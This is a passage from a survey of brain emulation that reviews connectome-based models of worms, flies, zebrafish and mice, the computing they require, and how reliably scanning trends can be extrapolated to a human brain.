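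Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proved. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said that brains are variable and full of backup circuits, and that learning changes their wiring, whereas a chip runs different software on fixed hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely agreed with the criticism of current methods, and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute welcomed it as a lesson in humility. Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, and note that starting up three games uses only a small part of what the chip can do.

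*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) considers using artificial neural networks as test subjects, since they are more like brains than a chip is. But nobody fully understands how these networks work, so it would be hard to tell whether a method had found the right answer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the chip study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data could not have supplied one.

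These arguments are about understanding the chip, and emulating it still succeeded. Its wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor gave a copy that reproduced the voltage on every wire and could run the games. The people who traced the wiring didn't first have to work out the chip's design from its activity. That supports Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that an inventory of parts and local rules can be enough for emulation. The failed analyses are a bigger problem for Kurzweil's easier route, which depends on working out what each brain region does.

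The chip was easier to model than a brain because all its transistors are of one type, and engineers know exactly how that type responds to its inputs. Jonas and Kording contrast this with the human brain, which has hundreds of types of neuron, each of which behaves partly at random and in ways that a connectome doesn't record.

### The case for wiring and simple neurons

The best evidence that wiring can make up for missing parameters comes from a model of the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) gave the model the measured wiring, left the properties of its neurons and synapses open, and trained it to detect motion, a task the real circuit performs (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*). Training filled in the unknown values well enough for the model to predict how individual neurons respond, across dozens of experimental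 conditions according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that this strategy is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in the brains biologists have studied.

This result is a strong reason not to assume that a modeller must measure every channel. However, the approach depends on knowing the circuit's task. Biologists have a good idea of what the fly's motion circuit is for, but nobody can describe the task of most regions of human cortex precisely enough to train a model on it.

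Neurons also come in types, which could greatly reduce the number of unknowns. If each of 86 billion neurons had its own values for nine currents, a modeller would need 774 billion numbers. If there were 500 types and all the neurons of a type were identical, 4,500 would be enough. But neurons of the same type may not be so alike, since in the lobster measurements even the same neuron varied severalfold between animals. If a high density of one channel compensates for a low density of another, a neuron with the average amount of each may not behave like any real one.

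Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the missing rules in small animals, by recording the activity of neurons in a worm or zebrafish larva and then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animal. Software could learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, and modellers could apply it to larger brains that nobody can record in full. The Allen Institute likewise expects that scientists would have to infer what some human neurons do from their connections and the chemicals they release.

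The link between synapse size and strength already holds in a mammal, which gives this plan some support. It is much less certain that rules learned in a fly will work for a human neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, which would make the rules difficult to check. Cultures of human neurons could provide a partial test.

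### Learning and the single snapshot

Spikes and synaptic currents last milliseconds, and neuroscientists have well-tested equations for them. Neuroscientists can also describe changes that last up to a few seconds, such as a busy synapse weakening as it uses up its neurotransmitter and then recovering. Learning involves changes that last for hours, days or years, and the rules for those changes are much less certain.

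In one common model of learning, the change in a synapse's strength depends on which neuron fires first:

Δw = A₁ e^(−Δt/τ₁) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A₂ e^(−Δt/τ₂) if the receiving neuron fires first

where Δt is the time between the two spikes and the effect fades over tens of milliseconds. The synapse strengthens if its signal might have helped to cause the spike, and weakens if the signal came too late. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple rules of this kind miss the effects of bursts and of how fast the neurons are firing. Better models include several spikes at a time, or the flow of calcium into the cell.

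A scan can estimate w but can't measure Δw. To find the rule for Δw, a researcher has to know a synapse's state before and after a period of activity, and what that activity was. Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy destroy the synapse at the first measurement. Comparing animals that died at different stages of learning gives averages, not the history of any one synapse. Researchers can follow a few synapses in slices or cultures, but the molecular changes behind long-term learning are difficult to track in living tissue.

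An emulation without these rules might still react, and perhaps remember its past, but it could not form new lasting memories. With slightly wrong rules, it would gradually drift from the original. If a rule made a synapse 1% too strong each day, the error would compound to 20% in about 18 days, as large as the errors that disrupted the fly circuit. Real neurons adjust their own channels and synapses to keep their activity within a normal range. A model that included this self-regulation might correct some of its own errors, but a scan doesn't supply the rules for self-regulation either.

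But researchers may have to solve this problem only once. If the rules of learning are much the same in everyone, and people differ mostly in their wiring, each new emulation would need a new scan but not a new theory of learning.

### The computer that a model needs

Nobody can say exactly how large a computer a human emulation would need, because the answer depends on how much detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. It is easier to calculate a minimum for simple models. Synapses far outnumber neurons, so they account for most of the work. A model that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, and at one operation per update a human brain would take

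10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 10⁴ = 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations a second

The table assumes that a mouse has as many synapses per neuron as a human, and that the computer stores one four-byte number for each synapse.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 0.08–0.8 trillion | 100–1,000 trillion |
| Operations per second, at least | 8 × 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |
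| Working memory, at least | 0.3–3 terabytes | 0.4–4 petabytes |
| Hardware, according to Zanichelli and colleagues | a fairly small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) | a cluster like those that train the largest AI models |

The American supercomputer El Capitan has reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so it is already within the estimated range for simulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated these requirements for two models, one with integrate-and-fire neurons and one with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Both models leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term plasticity, and the estimates don't include the computation needed to fit them. More detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) concludes that simulating a whole brain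 in full biophysical detail is likely many years away and would be very inefficient.

Moving data around the computer is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Every two years, the peak speed of processors has tripled, while the rate at which they can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. These figures imply doubling times of 1.3, 2.9 and 4.1 years. A brain model constantly sends spikes between neurons stored on different chips, so a forecast based on processor speed alone will be too optimistic.

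One way round this is to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the sending neuron fires five times a second, the synapse needs five updates instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this approach to cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though it helps less in large, very active networks. Intel's Hala Point, which works this way, can hold 1.15 billion neurons, about 16 times as many as a mouse has, but with only about 110 synapses each.

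### A human-sized network

In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran a network roughly the size of a human brain on 14,012 GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

The researchers had no human connectome to copy. They estimated the density of neurons from MRI scans with voxels 3 millimetres across, and used diffusion MRI to estimate how likely each pair of voxels was to be connected. Each voxel holds about two million neurons on average, so no neuron in the model corresponds to a particular cell in anyone's brain. The model used integrate-and-fire neurons, with an average of 1,000 incoming synapses each in the cortex and nearby regions and 100 in the cerebellum and brainstem. Even 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each would have only 86 trillion in total, fewer than the lowest estimate for a real brain.

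Lu and colleagues then tuned the model to match fMRI data from people who were judging images. Its activity correlated with the real signal at more than 0.98 in the regions that received the input and at 0.75 across the cortex. After the model was trained further to predict how people rated the images, its predictions correlated with their actual ratings at 0.66.

This was a considerable feat of engineering, and it shows that existing computers can handle a network with about as many neurons as a human brain, but it is not evidence that the network is wired like one. Prinz and colleagues found hundreds of different settings of a three-neuron circuit that produced nearly the same rhythm, even though they could see the activity of every neuron. An fMRI signal blurs together millions of neurons over several seconds, so many more networks could match it. A more convincing test would be to predict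 how individual neurons respond to new situations, or what happens when an experimenter silences some of them.

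## What simulations of worms, flies and mice have reproduced

Kurzweil expected working models to follow soon after researchers had the data. Finished connectomes make it possible to test that expectation. Biologists have had the wiring of a worm since 1986 and of an adult fly's brain since 2024, and modellers have built simulations from both. But a virtual animal can behave realistically for reasons unrelated to its wiring, so it matters which parts came from the scan and which the modellers fitted or added by hand.

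### The worm after forty years

The form of *C. elegans* that biologists usually study is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. An ordinary laptop can run a simple model of a network that small, so computing power hasn't been the main obstacle for a long time.

The best-known attempt to simulate the worm is OpenWorm, an international collaboration. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour arises from its physiology. The collaboration built a simulator from interchangeable parts, including neurons modelled in electrical detail and a soft body that moves through simulated fluid. A 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, reports that the collaboration had joined its body simulator to a framework for building networks of neurons. Biologists could use the combined platform to test ideas about the worm, but it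 could not supply the numbers that a connectome leaves out.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, came closer to a working animal. It contains 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments that follow its real shape. The connectome determined which neurons could influence each other. The modellers adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms. With these strengths fixed, the network steered a simulated body towards food in a realistic zigzag, but it could not learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital copy of the worm's nervous system. Another model includes the whole connectome and produces forward and backward crawling, turns and avoidance, but only when the modeller stimulates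 the right neurons at the right times.

Forty years have not been enough partly because worm neurons are unusual. In most of them, voltage rises and falls smoothly instead of spiking, so a modeller needs to know how each one responds to every level of input. The 302 neurons also belong to about 118 types, fewer than three per type on average, so modellers learn little about most of the other neurons by measuring one.

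Signals also travel outside the wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, cite experiments showing that the worm's anatomy poorly predicts how activity spreads through its neurons. They attribute this to chemical signals that bypass synapses. Such experiments require recording from much of the nervous system at once, which biologists could not do in 1986. Researchers still depend on recordings. A team at MIT worked out how worms steer away from unpleasant odours by imaging their neurons as they crawled, according to MIT News' *Navigating nematodes, scientists map out how brains implement behaviors*.

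The slow progress also reflects a lack of people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, in any animal. The worm shows that a small, complete wiring diagram isn't enough to produce a model, but with so few people working on the problem, it doesn't show that turning a connectome into a model always takes decades.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

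Shiu and colleagues turned the map of a female fly's brain into a model in about the simplest way possible. All 127,400 neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units with identical properties. The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair, and software predicts from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases and therefore whether it excites or inhibits. The threshold, leak and delays come from earlier studies of flies. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse, so that a spike passing through n synapses gives the next neuron an input of

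± n × 0.275 millivolts

A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. Its voltage responds slowly and the input fades within milliseconds, so the voltage peaks at only about 16% of the input. About 160 excitatory synapses must therefore act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shiu and colleagues chose the value of 0.275 so that tasting sugar would activate a feeding muscle, and that changing it by 30% made little difference.

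A motor neuron called MN9 controls the muscle that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 runs. Since they had tuned the model to respond to sugar, the response isn't an independent test, but the shuffling shows that it depends on the fly's actual wiring.

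A better test came from living flies. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four lifted the proboscis. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure overstates its success, because only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of those 14 types with only one false alarm.

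Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct, or 84% excluding the 106 from this experiment. Some of the correct predictions were new to biologists. For example, the model predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and the experiment confirmed it. Earlier work had linked these neurons to an attraction to salt.

The model also did well on antennal grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, although the synapse counts suggest that both should activate it. Recordings from flies matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, but nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

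The failures follow from what the model leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real neurons are always active. In a real brain, one inhibitory neuron can silence another and so allow a third to fire, but in the model there is no activity to silence. This may explain why the model missed an inhibitory neuron that triggers feeding. It also missed one that seems to act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model has no hunger, learning or memory, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate.

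### Training a model to see

Lappalainen and colleagues filled in the missing numbers in their model of the fly's visual system by training it on film clips, not recordings from flies. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share the same properties, so the researchers had to find only 734 numbers. They built the wiring by combining partial reconstructions into a small repeating unit and copying it across 721 columns, so it isn't a scan of one fly's visual system.

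Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that detected motion best. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two best-known families of motion-detecting neurons, and which family responds to moving bright edges and which to moving dark ones.

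The researchers then removed parts of the model to see what had produced these results. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but did badly on motion. A network built only from data on which cell types connect to which made poor predictions even after training. Treating all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another was about as bad as using random values. A modeller therefore needs detailed wiring, a good list of cell types and a suitable task.

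Even with all three, training can produce the wrong circuit. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 trained models it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group beat the group that had the direction backwards by less than half a per cent. A recording from that cell type would show which models have its direction right, and would also identify the models that are right about two of the cell types that feed into it.

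### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's later account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious and describes the work as a combination of existing models.

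The brain was essentially the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, and the body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. The two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. When the body touched sugar or collected virtual dust, the software activated the corresponding sensory neurons. It read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. One pair controlled turning, for example, and another type set the walking speed. Existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned these commands into leg movements.

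Eon Systems compares its approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means that most of what viewers saw came from outside the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon used only a few and linked them to movements by hand. It also added the vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but calls the model's activity "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

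*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that the model left out the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that turn the brain's commands into steps. It argues that a short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could replace the simulated brain and produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and walking can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning even a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, would check whether the activity inside the model matches that of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

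These objections are right about the video, but they don't invalidate the earlier tests of the brain model, which didn't involve a body. Shiu said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth had warned the company, which he advises, not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

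Some reports also misuse the accuracy figures. An announcement quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the virtual fly a "behavior accuracy" of 91%, although Eon's own account of the fly gives no score. Both figures appear to be the 2024 scores, which measure the share of correct predictions about neurons. Most of those predictions were yes-or-no answers about whether a cell type triggers one movement.

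### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a realistic walk is weak evidence that a brain simulation is accurate. They connected a simulation of the 302 neurons of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They trained a separate artificial network by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, using recordings of real flies as the target. The virtual fly walked like a real one.

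All the learning took place in the added network, so the worm's connectome only had to supply varied enough activity. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done as well. Their paper doesn't report testing one, but the worm's wiring is about as unsuitable for the job as random wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the fly vision model, told The Transmitter that a random network might also have produced Eon's walking fly.

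The two systems differ slightly because Eon linked its brain model to the walking controllers by hand instead of training a network to do so. But in both, the ability to walk came from something other than the connectome. Training the connectome itself doesn't solve the problem. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly's wiring diagram as its architecture and learns to move a virtual body. Brunton and colleagues warn that changing a connectome's synapses during training makes it even harder to tell what the original wiring contributed.

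### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

Google announced the finished map of the male fly on 3 September 2026 in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulated sensory neurons and the resulting activity operated the controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as punishment. Another programmer used the map to play *Super Mario 64*, and her video showed Mario jumping and repeatedly running into walls. Others connected it to *Minecraft*, a robot and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

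Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those whose code he found did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* version said the model had learned one song too closely and couldn't play others, which means it hardly used what it saw. Mineault considers the fly's wiring "beside the point" in other projects where a flexible network on top of the connectome did the learning, or where training altered the connectome itself.

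He still welcomed the public interest and thought some real science might come of it. The male map is also better suited to this work than the one Eon used, because it includes the nerve cord. But even if the loop is complete, a game score is a poor test of a fly model, because nobody knows how well a real fly would play *Doom*. It would be more useful to compare the model with a shuffled copy of the connectome, since the real wiring would have added nothing if the shuffled copy played equally well.

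### What an untrained connectome can do

Minnick and colleagues ran that kind of comparison in October 2026. They used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord with 172,433 neurons and kept the values from the 2024 model without any training. They first tested 15 pathways that biologists already understood, and seven passed. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, stop doing so when the researchers shuffled the wiring, and meet a standard that they had based on real flies and written down in advance.

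A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's incoming synapses. Several failures had clear causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, for example, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, about 0.5% of that neuron's input. In real flies, electrical junctions strengthen this connection, but the map doesn't include them. When the researchers added a strong enough connection by hand, the pathway worked.

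Some of the passes are questionable. Two steering pathways passed because they increased activity in the leg neurons on the correct side. But in the simulated body, more activity on one side turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Real steering neurons work partly by reducing existing activity, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. With constant input from the smell receptors, some of the steering neurons did turn the fly the right way.

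Minnick and colleagues then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and released 20 simulated flies into nine arenas with 32 sources of odour. The flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7%.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an untrained connectome can contribute to behaviour in a virtual body, but the contribution was small. A handwritten rule set the turning direction by comparing the smell on the left and right. The brain supplied a single number that controlled whether the fly approached or avoided the odour, and how strongly. The real wiring performed much better than a shuffled version. But when the researchers removed the mushroom body, the region that produces this number, and used a constant instead, all 20 flies reached every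 source in a simpler arena.

The same network could learn to avoid an odour after the researchers made two changes. They first added a rule that weakened certain synapses when a punishment signal arrived. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training, and none reached it afterwards. But punishment without the odour had the same effect, so the flies hadn't learned to connect the two. This happened because the network was too active. Any odour activated about 68% of the memory neurons, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, and they stayed active after the odour had gone. The researchers then cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, and the flies learned to avoid the odour only if the punishment came with it.

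| Model | Fitted or added by hand | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | connection strengths, fitted to recordings | moving towards food | realistic zigzag |
| Shiu and colleagues | one number, the effect of a synapse | 164 predictions about neurons | 91% correct |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 734 numbers, trained on a motion task | light or dark preference of 32 cell types | all 32 correct |
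| Eon Systems | links to the body, walking controllers | none reported | no score |
| Minnick and colleagues, no body | no new fitting | 15 known pathways | 7 passed |
| Minnick and colleagues, in a body | steering rule and gait | 32 odour sources | 95%, or 18% with shuffled wiring |

### Zebrafish and mice

Researchers have recorded activity in most of the zebrafish larva's brain but have not finished mapping it, the reverse of the situation in flies. In 2025, Google researchers and their collaborators released ZAPBench, a public test based on recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva. A model receives a short stretch of activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds for every neuron. The first models did better than simple guesses, such as each neuron's average activity, but could still improve a lot.

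These models learned from recordings alone. The researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish, so that later models can use both. Zanichelli and colleagues list benchmarks that combine recordings with a connectome among the field's recent advances. They want future tests to cover behaviour and responses to interventions, such as silencing a neuron, as well as predictions of activity.

In mice, most of this work concerns the visual cortex. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of the primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. They based its wiring on measurements of how often different types of neuron connect, rather than on one animal's wiring, and then tuned the connection strengths until the activity resembled recordings. They built one version with detailed, branching neurons and another with simple point neurons. The two versions had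 similar distributions of firing rates, which suggests that detailed neurons may not be necessary for every purpose. But the model's neurons don't correspond to particular cells in a real mouse, so the model can't predict what any particular cell will do.

Models trained only on recordings can make such predictions. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network, without a wiring diagram, on the activity of neurons in mice watching films. The network then predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films and to unfamiliar images such as noise patterns. It needed little extra data to adapt to a new mouse. The researchers also used what it had learned about each neuron to predict cell types and some of the connections in the cubic-millimetre sample of mouse cortex.

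Models trained only on recordings predict the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex at least as well as models built from anatomy. The comparison is uneven because the 2020 anatomical model used average wiring, so a good connectome might still improve predictions. Accurate prediction doesn't prove emulation, because a network can learn that two neurons tend to fire together without learning whether one drives the other. It may then be wrong about what happens when an experimenter silences one of them. The method also needs recordings of the neurons it predicts, which researchers can't get for most of a human brain.

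### From map to model

The time between a finished map and a working model depends on what counts as each. The table uses publication dates.

| Map | Model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | OpenWorm's simulator, 2014 | 28 years |
| Worm, 1986 | BAAIWorm, 2024 | 38 years |
| Female fly brain, October 2024 | Whole-brain model, October 2024 | none |
| Female fly brain, October 2024 | Eon's fly with a body, March 2026 | 17 months |
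| Female fly brain and nerve cord, preprint July 2025 | Untrained model with a body, October 2026 | 15 months |
| Male fly, preprint October 2025, journal September 2026 | Video games, September 2026 | 11 months from the preprint, days from the journal version |
| Zebrafish larva, whole mouse brain | no finished map to start from | not yet measurable |

The whole-brain fly model appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as the map. This makes the lag look shorter than it was, because several of the people who made the map also worked on the model and had the data before publication. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* says the map was complete in 2023, which would make the lag about a year. The worm's lag is a little exaggerated, since researchers published models of parts of its nervous system well before 2014.

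Even so, a fall from decades to about a year is progress. Modellers can now download a connectome, predict from the images which neurons excite and which inhibit, and run the resulting model with free software. Fly biologists can also activate one cell type at a time to check a prediction quickly. None of this was possible when the worm's map appeared. If someone published a mouse connectome tomorrow, a simple model of it would probably follow within a year or two.

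But the short lag in flies is only the time it takes to get a model running and show that it is right about some things. The best results are for short routes from a sense organ to a muscle, which biologists had already studied closely. Worm modellers tried something harder, simulating a whole animal moving through realistic surroundings. The lag to emulation is still unknown for both animals, because nobody has shown that a model of either one meets that standard.

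Modelling could also fall behind again in larger brains. Much of the fly's behaviour comes from wiring that is similar in every fly, whereas Mineault notes that learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. A mouse model would therefore need more than a map and a single adjustable number. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. BRAIN CONNECTS aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then.

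## How far the trends can be extrapolated

Given a doubling time, anyone can calculate when a trend would reach the scale of a human brain:

years to go = T × log₂(goal / latest value)

T is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The main trends in brain scanning give dates from 2058 to about 2230.

### Each trend carried to a human brain

The goals in the table are voxels of 10 nanometres for MRI, all 86 billion neurons for recordings and wiring diagrams, and a zettabyte for data. The cost goal is $1 per neuron, which would bring a human map down to $86 billion. The recording rate goal is about 17 trillion measurements a second, or 200 for each of the 86 billion neurons.

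| Trend | Latest value | Goal | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Years to go | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI resolution by volume | 0.4 mm, 2023 | 10 nm | 46 | 2.1–4.5 years | 95–205 | about 2120–2230 |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 10,000, 2025 | 86 billion | 23 | 3.6–7.4 years | 83–170 | 2108–2195 |
| Neurons filmed with calcium imaging | 1 million, 2025 | 86 billion | 16 | 2 years | 33 | 2058 |
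| Recording rate, measurements a second | 2 million, 2025 | 17 trillion | 23 | 2.6–4.3 years | 60–99 | 2085–2124 |
| Neurons in the largest finished connectome | 166,691, 2026 | 86 billion | 19 | 2.2–4.4 years | 42–83 | 2068–2109 |
| Cost per mapped neuron | $100, 2025 | $1 | 6.6 halvings | 5.3 years | 35 | 2060 |
| Data per fMRI study | 20 gigabytes, 2015 | 1 zettabyte | 36 | 26 months | 77 | 2092 |

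The starting value for electrodes is generous, since the best recordings of 2025 had only several thousand neurons.

Both doubling times for the recording rate come from the same research project. Zanichelli and colleagues report a 100-fold improvement since 2008, or a doubling every 2.6 years. A short summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives roughly fivefold growth in data acquisition per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years. Over 23 doublings, the slower rate delays the projected date by almost 40 years.

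At best, each date marks when one ingredient of an emulation would be ready. A complete wiring diagram in 2068 would still not include the ion channels and learning rules that a working model needs.

### Why the dates disagree

The doubling time has by far the largest effect on the forecast date. When 23 doublings remain, adding one year to the doubling time delays the date by 23 years. Assuming that electrodes start at 5,000 recorded neurons instead of 10,000 adds only one doubling, and making the goal ten times harder adds 3.3.

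The two wiring trends give different dates. Cost per neuron reaches its goal in 2060, but at the long-run rate the largest connectome doesn't reach human size until 2109. The dates differ because the size trend also depends on how much is spent on each map, and extending it assumes that budgets will stay small. The worm's map cost about $5 million in today's prices (302 neurons at $16,500 each). At $100 per neuron, the male fly's would cost about $17 million. In 40 years, the largest map grew more than 500-fold while its cost only about tripled.

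A richer sponsor would get a human map sooner. If the cost per neuron keeps halving every 5.3 years, a human map would cost $86 billion in 2060, $1 billion in about 2095 and around $150 million in 2109. These dates are probably too early, because the starting cost of $100 per neuron comes from very small animals. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and starting from that figure would delay each date by nearly 18 years.

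### What an extrapolation assumes

A trend is useful here only if what it measures brings brain simulation closer. Growth in data per fMRI study does not, because even a zettabyte of fMRI scans wouldn't show individual synapses. At 1.5 gigabytes per person, the average in the OpenNeuro archive, collecting that much data would also require about 670 billion people, some 80 times the world's population.

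Extrapolation also requires enough data points to estimate the slope reliably. Each MRI doubling time is calculated from only two values, one from 2005 and one from 2023. The connectome record includes only a few finished maps, and starting the trend in 2020 instead of 1986 makes the projected date 41 years earlier.

Exponential extrapolation doesn't account for the limits of several of these technologies. The drift of water molecules prevents MRI from ever reaching a resolution of 10 nanometres, so the dates projected for it can't be met. Calcium imaging has the earliest date in the table, but light can't reach most of the brain, and the record hasn't grown since 2021. Enough electrodes to record every neuron would destroy much of the tissue. The wiring trends are the most believable, because microscopes can already resolve synapses and only have to cover more tissue at a lower price.

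Finally, extrapolation assumes that the sources of funding for past progress will continue. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that this assumption is safer for some parts of brain emulation than for others. Computer games and other mass markets pay for faster chips, but tools for handling large amounts of brain tissue or identifying synapses automatically have few customers outside neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom considered progress on those tools the hardest to forecast. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years. Mapping a human brain at Schons's estimate of $100 billion would equal 200 years of spending at that rate.

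More money might steepen the trends, but forecasters can't tell from past data by how much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two ways of forecasting costs. A general form of Moore's law uses only the passage of time, while Wright's law uses the total amount produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction. The two laws predict the same thing if production grows at a steady exponential rate, so forecasters can't use a record of steady growth to work out what a sudden burst of spending would do.

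### How forecast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. From each point in the past, they extended the previous five years' trend and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

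In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. The average squared error of a forecast is then approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks, which pile up. The second comes from getting the growth rate slightly wrong, a mistake that the forecaster repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back. Beyond that, the error in the growth rate dominates.

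The actual errors grew with the length of the extrapolation much as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and allowing for this roughly doubled the predicted squared errors.

Suppose a forecaster has 15 years of data and is typically wrong by a factor of 2 when forecasting 20 years ahead. By the formula, a forecast for 100 years ahead would be wrong by a factor of about 17. The MRI trend is worse than this example, with 18 years of data and at least 95 years to go. Only the cost per neuron has more years of data (39) than years left to reach its goal (35).

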